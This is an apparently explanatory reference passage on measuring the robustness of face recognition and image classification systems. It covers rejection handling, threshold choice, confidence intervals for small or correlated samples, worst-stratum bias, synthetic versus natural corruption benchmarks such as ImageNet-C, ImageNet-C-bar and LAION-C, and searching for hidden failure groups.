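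Overall accuracy treats every rejection as an error, even when it has the same effect as a correct answer. Half of the original pairs show two different people. If a stranger holds up someone else's card at a door and the system finds no face, the door stays shut, as it should. If half of the rejected pairs also show different people, counting rejections as "not the same person" would raise Aliyun's overall accuracy to about 55%. For the card's real owner, a rejection may mean only taking a second photograph, or it may mean being locked out. It is therefore best to report rejections separately for same-person and different-person pairs.

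Rejections can also distort an average over strata. Aliyun rejected every pair with salt-and-pepper noise, so it had no accepted pairs on which to compute accuracy for that corruption. Kang and colleagues entered the accuracy as 0%, which lowered Aliyun's average to 94.47% and left Tencent with the highest average, 96.71%. Over the other 19 corruptions, Aliyun averages 99.2% and Tencent 98.1%.

These results are also hard to compare with those of the 19 open networks. For the open networks, the researchers located and aligned the faces before adding noise. The services had to find the faces in the noisy pictures, and many of their failures happened at that stage. ArcFace's 93.21% under Gaussian noise and Tencent's 49.05% are therefore scores on different tasks.

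### One threshold or many

When Kang and colleagues tested the commercial services, they chose the best threshold for each dataset. An operator can't do this for new photographs without knowing the correct answers.

*Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a system could tell whether the person in a photograph was in a gallery of up to 12,926 people. The search photographs, or probes, showed both people who were in the gallery and people who were not. The study used the original probes, a blurred version and two versions with reduced resolution, the smaller of which was 14 by 14 pixels.

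One study set a threshold on good photographs and kept it for all the tests. As the probes got worse, it still rejected nearly everyone who was not in the gallery, but the share of enrolled people it recognised as enrolled fell below 2%. The study also tuned a separate threshold for each gallery and image quality. Accuracy here is the average of the success rates for enrolled and unenrolled people, so a system that rejects everyone scores 50%. On the degraded probes, the tuned thresholds were about 22 points more accurate on average than the fixed one. Tuning the threshold for each stratum would therefore have hidden a loss of about 22 points in a deployed system's accuracy.

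The researchers propose a method without a threshold. Ten networks search the gallery, and the system treats the person as enrolled only if all ten rank the same identity first. On degraded probes, this was about as accurate as the tuned thresholds. With one photograph of each person in the gallery and 14-by-14-pixel probes, it recognised only 27.7% of enrolled people as enrolled, but correctly excluded 98.1% of the others.

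A fixed threshold can also wrongly accept more strangers. *It's About the Face Impostor Distribution*, a NIST study by Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2015), tested three algorithms on 1,401 handheld videos of 265 people. The videos came from six locations, including a sunny lawn, a dark hallway and an office, and showed people carrying out tasks such as blowing bubbles or picking up a newspaper. For each algorithm, the researchers set one threshold that gave a false match rate of 10% over all the videos, then calculated the rate separately for 22 pairings of recording conditions.

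The false match rate ranged from 1% to 43% for one algorithm, from 3% to 27% for another and from 4% to 24% for the third. Some of this variation came from videos recorded in the same place and week, which had an average false match rate of 22%, compared with 9% for videos from different weeks. But even among videos from different weeks, the rates differed by factors of 22, 8 and 4.

In conditions where an algorithm accepted more same-person pairs (a higher verification rate), it usually accepted more different-person pairs too (a higher false match rate). The same was true for face size and head angle. A tester who looked only at the verification rate would call those conditions easy, when the algorithm was partly giving higher scores to all pairs.

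Most of these shifts were simple to correct. For each pairing of conditions, Phillips and colleagues subtracted the average score of different-person pairs from each score, then divided by the standard deviation of the different-person scores. For two of the algorithms, this cut the standard deviation of the false match rates from about 5 points to less than half a point. For the third, it rose from 3.4 to 4.7 points, but a version of the correction based on medians reduced it to 1.2. The correction requires scores from the same conditions, which the operator of a fixed camera can collect, but a police officer with a picture from an unknown camera usually cannot.

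Different changes to an image affect missed matches and false matches differently. *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (2023) found that blurring the probe image lowered same-person scores but hardly affected different-person scores. With a fixed threshold, blur therefore mainly causes missed matches. In an experiment with synthetic faces, *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) also found that blur and low resolution had the strongest effect on missed matches, while low contrast and high brightness could produce many false matches.

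*Threshold-Consistent Margin Loss for Open-World Deep Metric Learning* (2023) calls the need for different thresholds on different groups of images "threshold inconsistency" and proposes a score to measure it. The FRVT 2002 method reveals the problem more simply, by applying a single threshold and reporting both rates for every stratum. The tester can add a second comparison with the false match rate set to the same value in every stratum, which measures how well the system can still tell people apart after the scores have shifted.

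### How many images a stratum needs

A score from a limited number of images is uncertain even if the test has no other fault. Testers usually express this with a 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method that would include the true value in 95% of repeated tests. For face verification, Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, recommend a version of the Wilson interval. For an accuracy p on n independent images, the basic formula is

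[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The table applies it to four sample sizes from past tests: ImageNet-X's smallest group, FERET's fc and FB probe sets, and the pairs in LFW. The last column gives the highest error rate that is still plausible if the system makes no errors in the test.

| Images or pairs | 95% interval at 80% accuracy | Upper limit on the error rate after zero errors |
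|---|---|---|
| 41 | 65.4% to 89.4% | 7.0% |
| 194 | 73.8% to 85.0% | 1.5% |
| 1,195 | 77.6% to 82.2% | 0.25% |
| 6,000 | 79.0% to 81.0% | 0.05% |

A system that scores 80% on 194 probes could plausibly have a true accuracy of 75% or 84%, but neither value is plausible if it scores 80% on 1,195 probes. Halving the width of a confidence interval takes about four times as many images. At 80% accuracy, a margin of ±2 points requires about 1,540 images per stratum.

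If the true error rate is e, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent images is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit of e ≈ 3/n. To support a claim that the false match rate is below one in a million, a tester therefore needs about 3 million independent pairs of images of different people, with no false matches. The simpler interval found in many textbooks, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed error rate, has zero width when there are no errors, which wrongly suggests that the system is perfect.

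### Several images of one person

Results for pairs that include the same person are rarely independent, so the statistical model for the 2006 vendor test had a term for each person. Fogliato and colleagues used simulated data for 50 people, with five images each, to show how ignoring this can mislead. Each person appears in 1,225 of the 30,625 different-person pairs, so one person who resembles many others can affect a large part of the result. In their example, two algorithms had the same true false match rate, but an interval calculated as if the pairs were independent could have led a tester to conclude that one was worse.

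The Good, the Bad and the Ugly has 3,297 same-person pairs in each part, but they come from only 437 people. If the pairs were independent, the verification rate of 0.15 on the Ugly part would have a margin of about 1.2 points on either side. If all of a person's pairs succeeded or failed together, there would be only about 437 independent results, and the margin would be about 3.3 points. The truth lies between these extremes. A common approximation for the effective number of pairs is

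n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the average number of pairs per person and ρ is the correlation between results for the same person. With m = 7.5 and a correlation of 0.3, the 3,297 pairs are worth about 1,100 independent ones, which gives a margin of 2.1 points.

A tester can also estimate the margin by resampling. The program draws people at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score from all the comparisons among them. It does this many times, and the spread of the scores gives the interval. Drawing individual pairs instead would ignore the connection between one person's results and make the interval too narrow. Fogliato and colleagues found that resampling people works well when errors are fairly common but becomes unreliable when they are rare. If the test contains no errors, for example, neither does any resampled set. For low error rates they recommend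 the Wilson interval, with n reduced because the comparisons are not independent.

Altering the same photograph in many ways creates a similar problem. OODFace has 100 corrupted versions of each LFW pair, but they show the same 6,000 pairs of faces, so the average is less precise than one from 600,000 independent results. Adding more versions helps measure the effect of the corruptions, but not how well the system would perform on other people.

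Intervals of this kind don't account for a change of population. For example, the average scores of FERET's six groups of people differed by more than one would expect from the interval for any one group.

### Comparing two systems on the same images

When two systems see the same images, checking whether their intervals overlap wastes information. Suppose A gets 800 of 1,000 images right and B gets 830. The strength of the evidence depends on the images that only one of them gets right. If A alone gets 10 right and B alone gets 40, McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, gives (40 − 10)² / (40 + 10) = 18. This is far above the usual limit of 3.84, so B is very probably better on images like these. If the counts are 150 for A and 180 for B, the result is 30² / 330 = 2.7, and the same 3-point lead could be due to chance. The test assumes independent images, so a face test with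 several pairs per person would need to resample people here too.

Published averages aren't enough for this calculation. Whether AdaFace's lead of 0.04 points over ArcFace is reliable depends on which pairs each network got wrong. Testers can solve this by publishing every system's answer for every image, which takes little space and also lets others regroup the strata.

### Picking the worst of many strata

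The lowest of many scores usually understates the system's true accuracy on that stratum. Suppose that a system has a true accuracy of 80% on each of 20 strata, and the tester uses 100 different images for each. By chance alone, the lowest score will be about 72% on average. It would be wrong to report that stratum as a weakness, because the system is equally accurate on all 20. With 1,000 images per stratum, the lowest score would average between 77% and 78%.

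This also makes worst-stratum scores hard to compare between tests. A test with more strata, or smaller ones, will tend to give the same system a lower worst score.

Even with a 95% interval for each of 20 independent strata, the chance that at least one interval misses the true accuracy is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Using 99.75% intervals reduces that chance to about 5%. At 80% accuracy and 100 images per stratum, this widens the margin of error from about 8 points to 12.

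It is often more efficient to pick the lowest-scoring strata in one set of images and test them again on new images of the same types. A real weakness should appear again, while a score that was low by chance will usually rise towards the others. In a face test, the new images should show different people, because the same few difficult faces could otherwise produce the same low score twice.

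## Whether results carry over to untested variations

A split test covers only the variations on its list, but people who use the results usually want to know about other variations too. If a classifier does well on noise, blur and fog, they may infer that it will also cope with dust, glare and whatever else occurs where they install it. That inference assumes the score reflects a general ability to handle changed images rather than familiarity with the changes in the test.

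*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) reports a case in which good results on a change of camera or year did not carry over to a change of country. A ResNet-50 network was trained to recognise 20 types of business from Google Street View photographs of shop fronts, all taken in the United States, Canada and Mexico in 2019 with a new camera system. Its error rate was 27.2% on further photographs taken under the same conditions, 28.6% on photographs from an older camera, 27.7% on photographs from 2017, 28.3% on photographs from 2018, and 56.7% on photographs from France.

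A tester who checked only changes of camera and year would have called this network robust. It may have passed those two tests because the pictures had hardly changed. The researchers could find no consistent visible sign of the camera or the year, whereas French shop fronts look noticeably different.

### From synthetic changes to natural ones

Most robustness tests of classifiers use synthetic changes, which a program applies to existing photographs. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) asked whether robustness to these changes predicts robustness to natural ones, where the photographs are unaltered but were collected differently. They tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions. One of the natural tests was ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure.

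Networks that are better at recognising objects tend to do better on every test, whether or not they are robust. To separate the two, Taori and colleagues took 78 networks with no special robustness training and fitted a curve, β, that gives the usual accuracy on the changed images for each level of ordinary accuracy. A network's "effective robustness" is its distance above this curve:

ρ = accuracy on changed images − β(accuracy on ordinary images).

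Suppose that networks with 76% ordinary accuracy usually get 64% on the new photographs. One that gets 66% has an effective robustness of 2 points.

Among the networks outside the group of 78, effective robustness on synthetic corruptions had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so one accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. For adversarial changes, the correlation was −0.05. These weak correlations are less surprising given how little variation there was to predict. Among the more accurate networks, the main exceptions to the curve were trained on far more data, and even they gained only 1 or 2 points on ImageNetV2.

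Taori and colleagues caution that their result averages many corruptions, and that some single ones, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted natural robustness better than others. But networks trained with brightness changes or Gaussian blur did not have substantial effective robustness on the new photographs. A corruption can therefore help testers predict which networks will do well without being useful for training.

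Effective robustness can also mislead when considered alone. On one set of video frames, networks trained against adversarial changes were on average 6.7 points above the curve. Yet for ResNet-50, this training lowered accuracy on the same frames by an average of 8.5 points. It also lowered ordinary accuracy, and the curve predicts lower accuracy on the frames for networks with lower ordinary accuracy.

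### The case for synthetic tests

Hendrycks and colleagues replied with natural test sets that resemble the synthetic changes more closely. They collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr and found that every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these. They also built ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 paintings, toys, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. ResNet-50 was wrong on 63.9% of them. Training with AugMix and DeepAugment, two kinds of augmentation (random alteration of the training images), reduced this to 53.2%. AugMix combines simple edits, and DeepAugment passes the image through a deliberately disturbed network.

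The error on ordinary photographs of the same categories rose only from 7.9% to 8.0%, so the network had not simply become better at recognising objects. Taori and colleagues analysed the same combination and found an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R, so the two groups agree about this case.

The same methods helped little on the French shop fronts. AugMix reduced the error from 56.7% to 55.4%, and DeepAugment raised it to 59.1%. In another test, on photographs of clothing, no method improved much more than its higher accuracy on ordinary images would explain. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that some methods help consistently with changes in texture and fine detail but not with changes such as geography, and that no method helps with every kind of change.

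They nevertheless call their results a "resounding validation" of synthetic tests, which is too strong. The results support using synthetic blur to predict the effect of real blur, and they show that augmentation can help with artistic renditions. They don't show that robustness to noise and blur carries over to foreign architecture. They also don't refute Taori and colleagues, who had left open whether particular synthetic changes predict particular natural ones.

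A more direct comparison matches each synthetic change with the real condition it imitates. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues did this in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) for networks that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. They trained the networks on the same collection of street photographs, then tested them on synthetic corruptions at severity level 3 and on real photographs taken in bad weather or at night. The table gives the correlation between the networks' scores on the two kinds of image.

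| Synthetic change | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog much better than synthetic fog did, so a corruption's name is a poor guide to which real condition it predicts. The synthetic fog may be too simple. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, and Wang and colleagues describe a later test set, ImageNet-3DCC, whose corruptions account for scene geometry to look more realistic. The brightness corruption makes pictures lighter, so it is a poor imitation of night.

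Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the average that researchers do not need to photograph such conditions, but their own result for fog is evidence against this. The correlations are also between raw scores, so some of the agreement comes from better networks scoring higher on everything, which effective robustness was meant to correct for.

Testers can also choose corruptions that help predict robustness to untested variations. In *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) grouped corruptions by how much they overlap. They used these groups to choose sets of corruptions that predicted robustness to natural corruptions better than existing benchmarks did.

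### Training on something similar to the test

Hendrycks and Dietterich asked developers not to train on ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, found that leaving out those exact corruptions isn't enough. For example, overlaying several copies of a training image, each shifted sideways, creates an image that looks much like motion blur. Networks trained on such images did better on motion blur, although their training included no blur.

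To measure the similarity, the researchers used a network trained on ordinary images, which turns each picture into a list of numbers called features. They described every edit by the average change it causes in these features. The distance between an augmentation method and a corruption is then

d = minₐ ‖f(a) − f(c)‖,

where f(a) is the feature change for one edit a that the method can produce, and f(c) is the average feature change for the corruption. The formula takes the closest edit instead of the average one because a network needs few examples. In a trial with a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

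Mintun and colleagues combined nine basic image edits in all 512 possible ways and trained networks with each combination on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. The networks tended to make fewer errors on a corruption when their training images were closer to it. The rank correlation between this distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of 15 corruptions.

They then built a new test, ImageNet-C-bar, to measure how much of the improvement on ImageNet-C would carry over to unfamiliar corruptions. They used a program to choose the ten corruptions, out of 30 new ones, that differed most from those in ImageNet-C. They set the severity of the corruptions so that both tests were about equally hard for a network with standard training.

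| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian score equally well on ImageNet-C, but on the new corruptions AugMix keeps more than half of its gain and Patch Gaussian keeps only an eighth. Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of the training images, which prepares a network for ImageNet-C's noise types but little else. AugMix uses a broader range of edits, so one of them is more likely to resemble a new corruption.

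The new test does not seem to be simply harder. Five networks that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent decline, and three did better on ImageNet-C-bar.

Even the remaining gains depend on a few corruptions. If a type of blue noise and a checkerboard pattern were removed from the ten corruptions, AutoAugment's error would be 57.3% and Patch Gaussian's 57.2%, compared with 57.4% for standard training. DeepAugment with AugMix reduced the error by 31 points on one kind of noise but by only about 2 on dark sparkles.

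Mintun and colleagues suggest that similarity may also explain the disagreement between Taori's group and Hendrycks's, because the two groups used different natural test sets. Mintun's group did not test real photographs. They recommend treating corruption types like any other data, using some types for development and holding back dissimilar ones for the final test.

### Side effects of augmentation

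Training for one variation can also make a network relatively weaker on another. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues used ImageNet-X to look for such effects. They trained many copies of ResNet-50 in the same way, changing only the random seed and the strength of one augmentation:

| Augmentation | Relatively fewer errors on | Relatively more errors on |
|---|---|---|
| Colour jitter (random changes to colour and brightness) | Colour, brightness, larger objects | Pose |
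| Random cropping | Pose, partial views, pattern | Uncommon subtypes |
| Gaussian blur | Texture, uncommon subtypes | Pose |

Colour jitter helps with changes in colour and brightness but hurts with changes in pose, which an overall accuracy figure could not have shown. A developer would also have had little reason to check its effect on pose, because changing an image's colours has no obvious connection with the direction an object faces.

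Here, "hurts" means that the researchers measured a higher error ratio, which is a group's error rate divided by the overall error rate. Suppose a network is wrong on 25% of all photographs and 20% of those with an unusual pose, a ratio of 0.80. If colour jitter reduces the overall error to 22% and leaves the pose error at 20%, the ratio rises to 0.91 even though the network makes no more errors on unusual poses.

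If the ratio for colour falls, another ratio has to rise. Each photograph counts towards one main factor, so the ratios of all the groups, weighted by size and including the photographs with no factor, always average 1. The experiment shows where the rise occurred. A developer can find out whether colour jitter makes a network worse at unusual poses by comparing its accuracy on those photographs with and without the jitter.

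### LAION-C and web-scale training data

Many recent networks are trained on hundreds of millions or billions of web images. Some of these images are blurred, noisy, foggy or heavily compressed, so ImageNet-C's corruptions are no longer new to such networks. The overlap with test corruptions that Mintun and colleagues found in augmentation can also arise unintentionally in web training data.

Networks trained on computer-generated pictures offer some evidence that exposure to corruptions during training matters. In *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024), the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on real photographs fell from 80.1% on clean images to 56.3% on images with shot noise, so it kept 70% of its accuracy. A version trained on generated pictures fell from 42.9% to 5.1%, keeping only 12%. The researchers attribute the difference to the corruptions already present in real photographs, although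 the second network was also much less accurate on clean images.

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, therefore designed a test with distortions that should be rare even on the web. Its name comes from LAION, a widely used collection of web images. There are six distortions, each with five levels:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the picture with another small photograph of similar colour.
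- Glitched shifts parts of the picture sideways and separates its colour channels.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture as short, bent line segments.
- Geometric shapes covers it with squares, circles and stars.
- Stickers covers it with small patches from other photographs.
- Luminance checkerboard makes neighbouring squares much lighter or darker.

To check that these are less familiar than ImageNet-C's corruptions, the researchers measured the distance between image collections in a network's features. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. They also point out that networks score lower on LAION-C, but this is weaker evidence because an image can be very hard without being unfamiliar, and they set the levels to make the hardest images almost impossible for either people or a standard network.

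The images belong to 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and chair, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. Nineteen people saw each image for 2.5 seconds before choosing a category. The table compares them with the network that had the highest average, a large one called EVA, and with GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI.

| Distortion | EVA | GPT-4o | Average person | Best person |
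|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 48.8% | 42.8% | 50.8% | 58.0% |
| Vertical lines | 53.6% | 45.4% | 43.6% | 55.3% |
| Glitched | 70.8% | 65.1% | 71.0% | 78.7% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 97.2% | 80.1% | 53.1% | 63.4% |
| Geometric shapes | 81.0% | 54.2% | 34.3% | 40.4% |
| Stickers | 53.4% | 36.5% | 29.1% | 35.7% |
| Average | 67.5% | 54.1% | 47.0% | 55.2% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or outperform the best people. The averages support this, but nearly all of EVA's 20-point lead over the average person comes from the last three distortions. On the other three, the best person did better than EVA. The "best person" results also come from different people, because each participant saw only two of the distortions.

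The result for stickers is the hardest to interpret. The stickers cover about 66% of the object at the lowest level and 92% at the highest. Li and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that some networks use the visible background, such as water around a boat. If so, a good score on stickers would not carry over to a boat on a trailer. A tester could check this by covering the object completely and leaving the background visible. If a network still labels the image "boat", it is relying on the surroundings.

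Some training methods may also have made the stickers more familiar to the models than intended. EVA learned partly by filling in hidden patches of pictures, and the researchers suggest this could explain its success with covered objects.

Results on ImageNet-C partly carry over to LAION-C. Among 40 networks that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation between the two tests (Kendall's tau) was 0.66, which means that about 83% of pairs of networks ranked in the same order on both tests and the other 17% ranked in the opposite order.

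LAION-C will measure robustness to unfamiliar changes only as long as developers don't train on it. When Li and colleagues trained one network on its distortions, accuracy on the vertical lines distortion rose from 51.2% to 93.6%. The distorted images therefore still contain enough information to classify most of them, but a high score after such training would be weak evidence of robustness to unfamiliar changes.

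GPT-4o is an old model, so its scores are weak evidence about current ones. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tested 11 newer models that answer questions about pictures, using 49 types of change in 133 settings. It describes them as "semantically strong but spatially fragile", which is another reason not to infer general robustness from a few types of change.

### Hidden strata

Results may fail to carry over even within a single stratum, because it may contain a hidden stratum, which is a group of images with unusual error rates that the test's labels do not separate. System A, from the first example in this reference, scored 88% on 1,000 photographs with changed lighting. Suppose that in 100 of them a lamp shines straight into the lens. If A is right on 25 of these and on 855 of the other 900, it scores 25% with the lamp and 95% without it, so the overall score does not reflect its accuracy on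 either group. A also scores 95% on ordinary photographs, so most of the lighting changes do no harm and the lamp accounts for the whole drop.

A person can look for such groups by reading through the errors, but only if the common property is easy to see and name. The one-word descriptions in ImageNet-X, which revealed no missing factor, have the same limit. An automatic search doesn't need a list of factors. A typical procedure has four steps:

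1. Run the system on labelled images and record which answers are wrong.
2. Use another network to turn each image into features, so that similar images have similar numbers.
3. Group the images by their features and look for groups with many errors.
4. Have a person or a language model describe what the images in each group have in common.

The search could find the photographs with the lamp even though nobody thought of "lamp in the lens" as a category. It could also find combinations, such as small dogs on patterned carpets.

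Because the search compares far more groups than an ordinary split test, more of them will look bad by chance. If a network is wrong on 10% of images of every kind and a program divides 50,000 images into 1,000 groups of 50, about 25 groups will contain at least ten errors, twice the expected number. The images in each of these groups will also share some property that a person could mistake for the cause. The problem is worse if the program uses the errors themselves to form the groups, because it can then gather wrong answers into one group and report that the group has a high error rate.

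Wrong labels also produce false discoveries, as they do whenever a tester selects the images that a system gets wrong. A tester can also misname a real group of failures. If the failing photographs of boats in fog mostly show small boats, for example, the cause could be the boats' size rather than the fog.

Testers should repeat the test on new images to see whether the weakness is real, as with any low-scoring stratum. To check whether the name is accurate, they also need similar images that lack the property it describes. For the boats, this means testing small and large boats, each in fog and in clear weather.

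A failure found with one network may also be a poor guide to how the next will perform. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Taori and colleagues found that networks less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on this set. Above that level, each extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet brought at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Newer networks therefore quickly closed the gap between their accuracy on the two sets, but they made slow progress on natural test sets that had not been selected this way.

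An automatic search also cannot find a group that is missing from the data. If Hendrycks and colleagues had collected photographs of shop fronts only from North America, no method of grouping them could have revealed the network's 56.7% error rate in France.
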